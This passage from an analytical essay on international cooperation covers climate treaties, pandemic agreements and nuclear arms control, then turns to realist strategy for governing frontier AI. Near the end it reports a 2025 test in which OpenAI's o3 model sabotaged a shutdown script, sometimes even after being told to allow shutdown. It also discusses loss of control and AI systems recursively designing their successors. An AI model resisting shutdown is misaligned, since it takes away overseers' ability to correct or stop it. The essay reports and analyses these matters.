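The superpowers still remained rivals. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, described how the programme produced smallpox as a weapon. Eradication made the weapon more dangerous because countries stopped vaccinating once the disease was gone.

### Climate

A stable climate is a public good, and for most of the past thirty years helping to preserve it has been expensive. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels in 2008–12, but required no cuts from China or other developing countries. Months before the treaty was finished, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement on those terms. President Clinton signed the protocol but never asked for the Senate's approval, and President Bush abandoned it in 2001.

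William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated in 2000 that Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it benefits of about $12 billion. Most later estimates of the damage from climate change are higher, so the true gap was probably smaller. Still, their estimate put costs above benefits, the reverse of the ozone estimates, which helps explain why the United States led on ozone but stayed out of Kyoto.

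Kyoto also had a weak penalty. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period, but it could avoid this by withdrawing. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part to the end had complied, nine of them by acquiring credits from elsewhere. Compliance was perfect partly because the United States and Canada were not taking part, and partly because industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed before the treaty existed.

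The treaty still seems to have had some effect. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that it cut emissions within the committed countries by about 7 per cent. But those countries then imported more goods made with fossil fuels elsewhere, so the emissions caused by what they consumed did not fall.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided Kyoto's problem by requiring less. Each government sets its own target, reports on it and renews it every five years, and faces no penalty for missing it. Almost every state joined, as Barrett's model would predict for a shallow treaty. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered it to withdraw from the 1992 convention underlying both agreements.

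Governments failed to agree on an overall "pact" at the annual climate conference in Antalya in November 2026 (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). They settled 36 narrower items, including some on climate finance (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*), but disagreed over fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), an account from the advocacy group Third World Network, blames the European Union for threatening to walk out unless the text called for a transition away from fossil fuels. Many developing countries thought the text already favoured European priorities and offered too little money. *Dette skjedde på COP31* (Øvrebø, 2026) mentions a report that the Paris goal of limiting warming to 1.5 °C is now out of reach, and experts who see a growing gap between governments'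 targets and what they do.

Even so, the outlook has improved since 2015. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming this century, compared with 3 to 3.5 °C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Much of the improvement comes from cheaper technology. Electricity from new solar plants cost about 90 per cent less in 2023 than in 2010, and China, which makes most of the world's solar panels, profits from selling them. The agreement may have helped by persuading investors that demand would last, but no one has measured this convincingly.

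Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that countries with strict climate policies form a club and put tariffs on imports from countries outside it. The European Union took a step in this direction in January 2026, when it began charging a carbon price on imports of steel, cement and several other goods, with a reduction for any carbon price paid abroad. This gives exporting countries a reason to tax carbon themselves and keep the revenue, though Chatterjee and Kung report that many developing countries object to the charge as unfair.

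### Pandemics

In 2020 WHO and its partners set up COVAX to buy COVID-19 vaccines and share them among countries. They aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered a little under half that. Rich countries had already reserved most of the early supply through their own contracts. India, where COVAX had ordered many of its doses, restricted exports during its own outbreak in the spring of 2021. By the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

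The failure is surprising if states cooperate whenever the benefits far exceed the costs. Staff at the International Monetary Fund estimated in May 2021 that spending $50 billion on vaccination and related measures would add $9 trillion to the world economy by 2025. But powerful states mainly had to give up doses, not money. In the first year, each dose sent abroad left one fewer for people at home, and few leaders were willing to explain that to voters. The United States stayed out of COVAX under President Trump and pledged it $4 billion under President Biden, but donated doses in large numbers only after most Americans who wanted a vaccine could get one.

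Governments tried to do better with the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding and which its member states adopted in May 2025. Under its central bargain, countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and in return participating manufacturers make 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO, at least half of that as donations. Governments can't sign the agreement until they finish an annex setting out the details. They missed the first deadline, in May 2026, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027. In September 2026, negotiators had still not agreed which pathogens the sharing system should cover or which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

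The United States will not be bound by the result. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, and the United States, which had been the organisation's largest funder, left in January 2026. It has since sought its own health agreements with African governments, including access to pathogen samples. A powerful state can hope to get better terms this way than in a negotiation among nearly 200 countries, as Krasner would expect.

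*Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* draws on Hoffman's review to question whether a vaccine treaty without enforcement would work, but still calls such a treaty essential. A government that keeps its doses in the next emergency will probably face little more than criticism.

### Why some efforts succeeded

| | Would a leading state gain if it paid alone? | Was a substitute or remedy available? | Did outsiders face a penalty? |
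| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone | Yes, by American estimates | Partly, and companies soon developed more | Yes, trade restrictions |
| Smallpox | Yes, but every country had to take part | Yes, a cheap and durable vaccine | No |
| Climate | Not under Kyoto, by estimates at the time | Not in 1997, but increasingly since | Not in the treaties |
| COVID-19 vaccines | In money, probably yes | Yes, but scarce in the first year | No |

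Ozone protection and smallpox eradication both had a leading state with strong reasons of its own to act and a remedy that cost little compared with the harm. Enforcement mattered only for ozone, because a country could profit by staying out of the ozone treaty but not by staying out of the smallpox campaign. This qualifies the conclusion Hoffman and his colleagues drew about enforcement, since a treaty may need fewer penalties if it turns a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt.

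The treaties seem to have changed the behavior of leading states least. The United States would have cut CFCs without the Montreal Protocol, and it left the Paris Agreement and the WHO when a president no longer wanted to belong. The protocol had more influence on countries that might otherwise have stayed out, including China and India, which were much weaker then than they are now. Getting such countries to join is still worth a great deal to a leading state, as the estimate of $2.2 trillion suggests, so it has a selfish reason to build institutions.

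None of these agreements required a great power to give up a weapon that its rival might secretly keep. Abandoning CFCs did not leave the United States open to attack if another country went on making them.

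## Arms control: when rivals have limited their weapons

Realists expect the least cooperation over weapons, and the record mostly supports them. States have usually armed without agreed limits, and in 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces. The lack of limits is puzzling even if every state is selfish. If two rivals each build 100 missiles, neither gains an advantage and both are poorer. They would do better to agree on the balance they are going to reach anyway and save the money.

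Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state can remove its rival's fear that it will cheat on an arms agreement by letting the rival's inspectors go wherever they like. They argue that states refuse because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it.

### The price of being inspected

In their model, one state may secretly arm, and its rival can tolerate this, arm in response or attack. The two can instead make a deal in which the rival rewards the first state for holding back. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme produces a weapon in a given period, and τ the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *G* is what the weapon would gain the cheat, compared with being caught, and *k* is what the programme costs. *S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war,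 which is also the most the rival can offer as a reward. Leaving out the discount on the next period, the first state keeps its word if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose. It loses the reward if the weapon succeeds and becomes known, or if the rival catches the programme first. Weapons that a state can build quickly need closer monitoring. If *S* is 20, *G* is 60 and *k* is 2, the rival must be able to detect at least 38 per cent of violations when λ is 0.2, and at least 71 per cent when λ is 0.3.

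Now suppose that inspections that catch more than 60 per cent of violations also reveal enough about the first state's defences to make attacking it worthwhile. For the slower weapon, any detection rate between 38 and 60 per cent keeps both sides safe, but for the faster one no rate does, so the two states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. States can avoid it only if they learn enough from spies and satellites without inspections.

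Their most surprising result is that, without the trade-off, rivals would always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, a deal would leave neither side militarily worse off than no deal, and would save both the cost of arming. This supports Keohane's view that a lack of information blocks cooperation, but in their model the information can also be dangerous. The model also assumes that the two sides can agree on terms, which Fearon showed may take years.

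Naval treaties fit the argument well. In 1922 and 1930, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections, because battleships take years to build and are impossible to hide. Aircraft and armies were harder to limit, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. France would not accept limits on them unless inspectors could check on Germany. Britain refused inspections because its war stocks had fallen dangerously low. It had promised to defend France against a German attack, and an inspection would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to keep that promise.

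Iraq is a more disputed case. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors looked for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed agents among earlier inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the war of 2003. Their claim about inspections is better supported than their claim about the war. Inspectors returned in November 2002 with much wider access, including to palaces, and found no such weapons, but the United States invaded anyway.

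### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In 2023, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe sorted 24 kinds of weapon by two properties. One is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The other is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines how much else the inspectors will see.

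| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell from civilian versions | Long-range missiles since about 1970. The best prospects for limits. | Warships, tanks. States have agreed limits but relied on spying or restricted inspections. |
| Hard to tell from civilian versions | Nuclear materials. Limits need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate. | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites. Almost no agreements. |

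Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand group a "dead zone" and expect artificial intelligence to fall into it. Anti-satellite weapons show the difficulty. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on limiting them between 1978 and 1989, and all three failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Closer inspection might have settled such questions, but the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could expose secrets about other military and civilian uses of space.

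The sorting involves some judgement. Vaynman and Volpe, for example, class military aircraft as easy to tell apart from civilian ones, although Vaynman's earlier work with Coe blamed the failure to limit air forces between the wars on the similarity between the two. Vaynman and Volpe also don't claim that technology decides everything. Even where rivals could check that a limit was being kept, one of them might still prefer to arm.

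### The American plan of 1946

In June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous step in producing atomic energy and inspect all countries. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would destroy its own bombs once the controls were working.

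The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before controls. Each order favoured the state that proposed it. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have given up its programme and opened its territory while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have known how to build more even after destroying them. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed with no reliable way to check a rival that was already working on a bomb with the help of spies. In December a UN commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never carried out, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

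Few proposals have included so strong an institution, so the failure is hard to blame on poor design. The trade-off explains part of it, because inspectors would have seen how badly the war had damaged the Soviet Union. But Stalin wanted a bomb of his own, and he would probably have refused even perfectly safe inspections.

### Who may have nuclear weapons

The two superpowers found it much easier to agree on restraining other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire them and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear plants. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament. None of the five has disarmed, and no one can penalise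 them for failing to do so.

This looks like a realist's idea of a treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because they thought such challenges would make war more likely. In the 1970s, the United States also enforced the bargain outside the treaty by pressing South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on American protection, to stop working towards nuclear weapons.

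Members without nuclear weapons still benefited, because the treaty also restrained their neighbours. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, giving the Soviets less reason to attack. Vaynman and Volpe add that governments could accept such inspections because nuclear plants are few and separate from most other military activity.

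President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. Many governments would have gone without the bomb anyway. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this selection problem in 2016 and still found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The treaty therefore seems to have changed what some states did, though it required least of the strongest ones. It also shows that a self-serving bargain between great powers can benefit most other countries.

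### Missiles and missile defences

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of long-range missiles and allow inspections to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused. Eight years later the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements that did not require inspectors. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each side's defences against such missiles to two sites, later reduced to one. Each government promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance, or to hide its missiles from them.

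Coe and Vaynman credit the agreements to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to Soviet nuclear missiles becoming easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s both used the same boosters and launch pads, but by the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos. Both explanations are about information, but the balance of power had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have preserved a large American lead, whereas by 1972 the Soviet Union had more launchers than the United States. Grieco would have expected the 1964 proposal to fail because of that American lead alone.

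The treaty limited missile defences, even though they kill nobody, for fear that a state might strike first and then use them to stop the few missiles its victim had left. A rival would build more missiles to prevent this, and the race would continue. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained the idea to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin found it perverse. Five years later his government signed the treaty. Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that American specialists developed the idea and that it spread from them to Soviet officials. Soviet leaders also had a simpler reason to sign, since they feared that American technology would let the United States win a race to build defences.

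Maurer (2018) identifies three aims of arms control negotiations in *The Purposes of Arms Control*: disarmament, stability and advantage. He finds that the Nixon administration pursued several of them at once with the ABM Treaty. The launcher freeze also mixed these aims. It held back Soviet construction while the United States was building no new launchers, and it left both free to put several warheads on each missile, a technology in which the Americans led. The two sides added thousands of warheads in the 1970s, so the freeze was shallow in the sense that Downs and colleagues use.

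The ABM Treaty was deeper and lasted thirty years. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke its terms, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. It did so without a court order because it wanted further agreements and the United States had made the radar an obstacle to them, which is how Keohane expects reputation and linked issues to work. The United States left the treaty in 2002 to build defences against smaller states. Russia objected but was too weak to impose serious consequences.

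### A ban without inspections

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons. It is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found on a technology in their dead zone, and it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where five great powers have a veto.

The United States gave up little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might be cheap enough for weaker countries to copy. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme, hiding much of it behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk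 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but the extent of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

The case strongly supports Mearsheimer's argument. A great power signed a ban, cheated on an enormous scale and avoided punishment for almost two decades. It could keep cheating because laboratories that make vaccines look much like those that make weapons.

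From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections. The United States rejected the draft inspection agreement in 2001, arguing that visits would endanger the secrets of its biodefence programme and its drug companies without reliably catching cheats. If that judgement was right, the draft failed both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements. Most members still appear to have kept to the ban, but they may have had little military use for biological weapons.

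### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further than SALT. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not track these missiles reliably because they were small and travelled on mobile launchers, so the two governments needed inspections.

The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union suspected espionage, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept the proposal either, since it would have let Soviet inspectors into plants working on stealth aircraft. The second round of talks produced a narrower scheme, in which each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. At the Soviet plant, the Americans used a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was banned,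 without revealing the design of permitted ones. Some cheating could still go unnoticed under the treaty, but probably too little to matter. The treaty is the clearest evidence that careful design can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy, although both governments had to want an agreement before they would look for such a design.

The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Soviet missiles of this range could not reach the American mainland, while American ones in West Germany could hit the western Soviet Union within minutes. Moscow may therefore have gained at least as much safety as Washington, even though a simple count of relative gains suggests it should have refused.

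The United States accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. China, which had never joined, had meanwhile built a large force of missiles in the banned range. The treaty had suited a world with two superpowers, but it benefited the United States less once China could build missiles that the United States could not.

### Why the Soviet Union gave way

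The INF Treaty was part of a larger Soviet retreat. By 1991 the Soviet Union had withdrawn from Afghanistan, accepted further unequal arms cuts and given up control of its allies in Eastern Europe. Richard Ned Lebow argued in 1994 that realists could not explain this. By realist logic, he argued, a declining power should hold on to the territory that protects it. Nor could economic decline alone explain the retreat, since the Soviet economy was already slowing when earlier leaders deployed new missiles and invaded Afghanistan. Lebow attributed the change after 1985 to Mikhail Gorbachev's belief that neither superpower could be safe while the other felt threatened.

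In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista traced some of Gorbachev's ideas to scientists. Soviet and Western physicists had discussed arms control since the 1950s at private international meetings called the Pugwash conferences. In 1986 Soviet scientists persuaded their government to let an American environmental group place seismic instruments near its main nuclear test site. That made it harder for Soviet officials to claim that foreign monitors were unacceptable in principle.

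Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied in 2000 that economic decline explained most of the change in Soviet policy. Soviet growth had almost stopped, and defence took perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of national output, about three times the American share. The Soviet Union was also cut off from the international networks of firms that increasingly produced advanced technology. Many generals and party officials who disliked Gorbachev's ideals still accepted retrenchment because they had no better plan. Their acceptance is strong evidence for the economic explanation, because they reached similar conclusions about the cost of the old policy without sharing the new ideas.

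Economic decline explains why the Soviet leadership wanted to spend less on the Cold War, but the leadership could have done so in several ways. Robert English, who replied to Brooks and Wohlforth in 2002, argued that another leader might have cut costs slowly while holding on to Eastern Europe. North Korea has kept arming in far worse economic conditions.

Economic decline alone can't explain the timing of one Soviet concession. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev refused any agreement on missiles unless the United States also limited its planned missile defence. He dropped that condition for the INF missiles in February 1987, two weeks after the physicist Andrei Sakharov had publicly argued for doing so. The Soviet economy had not changed much in those four months. Sakharov was not the only person giving this advice, and Gorbachev had political reasons to want a success.

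Scientists told Gorbachev that the American missile defence would probably not work and that the Soviet Union could counter it cheaply if it did. Like the Algerian minister in Haas's Mediterranean case, he could change policy on such advice without caring more about foreigners. His refusal to use force in Eastern Europe in 1989 is better evidence that his aims had changed too. Economic pressure probably made some retreat likely, while ideas had more influence on how fast and how peacefully it happened.

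### New START and the absence of limits

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons was New START, which the two countries signed in 2010. Each could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits.

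New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals uncapped for the first time in more than half a century (Associated Press, *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China*, 2026). Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. As the six months ended, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Russia had offered to keep the main limits temporarily, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

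China has little reason to accept a cap now. The Pentagon estimates that it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so a freeze would preserve its inferiority much as the 1964 proposal would have preserved the Soviet Union's. Under an equal limit of 1,000 warheads each, the United States might fear facing 2,000 if Russia and China acted together. It could ask for a higher limit than either, but they would have no reason to agree. Snidal showed that additional states can ease the fear of relative gains, but that fear can grow when two of three great powers might combine against the third.

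President Trump said in May that President Xi had responded positively to the idea of a three-way cap. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that the White House's own account of their meeting dealt mainly with economic ties. The two met again, this time with President Putin, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint statement affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must not be fought, and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it set no limits. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Cole (2026), in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit*, that China had avoided committing to three-way negotiations it considers unfair.

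Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while its rivals want to overturn the existing order. The INF Treaty is hard to reconcile with this claim, unless it was an exception that only Gorbachev made possible. Good monitoring should also allow states with opposed aims to reach a deal, if they can accept what it reveals about them. His argument is more convincing against signing agreements like the Biological Weapons Convention, which depend on a rival's good faith.

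### Helping a rival prevent accidents

Even without arms limits, a nuclear power has reason to worry about how safely its rival handles its weapons. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with coded locks, called permissive action links, to prevent unauthorised use. The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to do the same, and in December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech. Sharing the idea served American interests, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

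Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines when the United States has shared techniques for keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that complicated techniques are harder to share than simple ones. A government can explain a simple idea in a speech, but a complicated system may require specialists from both countries to work together for years, which takes more trust and may reveal how the weapons work. After 2001, for instance, the United States spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal but withheld its most advanced locks, partly to protect American designs. Pakistani officials feared that American equipment might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

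The cooperation went furthest with Russia in the 1990s, when American money and specialists helped to secure nuclear material and dismantle leftover Soviet weapons. Russia was then weak and fairly friendly, so this was an easier test than the advice of 1962. Safer weapons can also help a rival militarily, because a government that trusts its locks can keep more weapons ready to fire. American leaders seem to have judged that an accident was the greater danger.

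Nuclear cooperation between the United States and China began because both sides expected to benefit. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China was a latecomer and eager to learn, while the Americans wanted to resume scientific contacts that the revolution of 1949 had interrupted. Exchanges between their weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid accusations of Chinese espionage. In 2016 the two governments opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official work there. Chinese and American experts nevertheless met at the centre again in July 2026.

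## What realism implies for governing AI

Realists can treat AI as they treated battleships and missiles, as something that changes how much power each state has. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, meets several of the conditions under which fear of a rival's gains tends to prevent agreement. The same model can help a company write software and help an army break into a rival's networks. The United States and China worry mainly about each other, and neither can predict which of them will gain more from the next advance.

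### What realists should expect

Realism predicts that a leading state will resist limits on how capable its own AI may become, but that the limits each side proposes will depend on who is ahead. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and its rival's scores 80. Freezing both at their current scores keeps the leader 20 points ahead, while a common ceiling of 100 lets the rival catch up. The leader will therefore prefer the freeze and the rival will prefer the ceiling, and each may prefer to keep competing rather than accept the other's proposal. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a similar position in 1964, when the United States proposed freezing missile numbers.

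Great powers should find it easiest to sign agreements that require them to give up little, like the American-Chinese channel for AI incidents, or that restrict other states more than themselves, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. A realist would not be surprised if Washington and Beijing agreed to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states while placing no limits on their own.

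Each state should also use institutions to spread its own standards, because a country whose chips, models and rules others adopt gains customers and leverage. Mearsheimer's idea of "bounded orders" suggests two sets of AI institutions instead of one, and Carr would expect each side to describe its own as good for everyone. A state that controls something its rival needs, such as advanced chips or the machines that make them, should withhold it, as the West withheld technology from the Soviet bloc. The rival should then try to make the technology itself.

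Weaker states can't compete at the frontier, so they should either hedge by dealing with both leaders or balance. They can balance by pooling their resources or by siding with the less threatening leader. Some will join an American or Chinese arrangement because staying outside has become worse than it was, as Gruber argued about Mexico.

These predictions would be wrong if a leading state accepted a verified limit on its AI that made it give up a real lead over its main rival. Such a case would not count against them if the state feared its own AI as much as its rival's, but realists disagree about whether states have reason to fear their own AI that much.

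### Winning and keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls his position "AGI realism" in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. In the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence the most powerful weapon people will ever have built. He concludes that the United States must lead and take the dangers seriously. In his view, it therefore can't simply pause, and has to build the power stations and data centres at home and stop Chinese spies from stealing AI laboratories' secrets.

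Aschenbrenner also argues that American leadership is the only path to safe AGI, because a country can slow down to work on safety without falling behind only if it is well ahead of its rival. He would offer China a deal, but only once it was clear that the United States would win. Powell's work on relative gains suggests a problem with this timing, since China would have to trust the promises of a state that was about to become strong enough to break them.

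Aschenbrenner's position is only partly realist. He writes that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first", whereas Mearsheimer would expect the same rivalry with a democratic China. A Chinese official could accept all of Aschenbrenner's strategic reasoning with the two countries swapped.

Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for speed in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states can't tell how advanced their rivals are, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps can't easily avoid this objection, because racing states have good reason to hide their progress.

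A lead may also be harder to keep than Aschenbrenner expected. *Situational awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong and four unsettled. The wrong one was that openly published models would fade. A leading country has less to withhold if anyone can download a model not far behind the best.

The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, has the same general aim. It calls for exporting American chips, models and standards to allies, enforcing chip controls more strictly and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the government had a duty to promote American technological leadership as well as protect it, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). The historian Niall Ferguson (2026, *Artificial Intelligence and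 Global Security*) writes that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that conflict with a strategy of "global AI dominance".

Seeking a general lead in technology is different from rushing to build superintelligence. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. On that view, there is no point at which one country wins everything, so a government has less reason to panic if its rival's best model is a few months ahead.

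### The case against arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the American plan pays too little attention to geopolitics, noting that it mentions China only twice. They argue that Washington and Beijing want incompatible world orders, and that because AI is a means of shaping that order, states will undermine any rules that really limit it. They follow the strategist Colin Gray, who held that rivals with opposed aims can't agree on meaningful limits.

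They give two reasons why China would nevertheless favour AI arms control. American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party could ignore it at home. And China is behind in frontier models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down. Being behind gives China a reason to want controls if it expects to cheat, or if the treaty sets a ceiling that China has not yet reached. Otherwise, a verified freeze would keep China behind.

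They object to verification because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could count. They also doubt that inspectors could enforce limits on computing time, engineering talent or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone can copy. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty, which the other powers knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. They add that Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of 1953, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology, sometimes helped them towards weapons. They therefore suspect that China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would spread American know-how under Chinese rules.

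Their alternative is for the United States to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the inputs to advanced AI, including chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing, software and skilled people. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and think good enforcement could make it ten. Current enforcement has gaps. In 2025 Singapore charged three men over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services.

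This remedy requires some of the visibility that Dodge and Hochberg think a treaty would lack. Officials who can track advanced chips well enough to keep them from China could also count many of them under an agreement. But an exporter can stop a sale at home, whereas a treaty might need inspectors in Chinese data centres and would have to cover chips that China makes itself. The historical argument also omits successes such as the INF Treaty.

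Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge the danger of losing control of AI. They cite a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They still recommend going as quickly as possible, because they expect China to go ahead whatever the United States does.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja defend it in more detail in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

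*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if only one state had superintelligence, it might quickly invent weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrent. No promise of peaceful use would reassure those rivals, who would also be in danger if the state lost control of the AI. The most likely route to such a monopoly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and design their own successors. Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to stop an attempted recursion before it succeeded.

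Rival states also have the means to stop each other's AI projects. Frontier AI depends on huge, hot data centres that are difficult to hide underground, on laboratories with weak security and on fragile supply chains for chips. A rival could secretly sabotage a training run, launch a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If each government knows the other would do this, neither should expect a bid for monopoly to succeed, and both may hold back.

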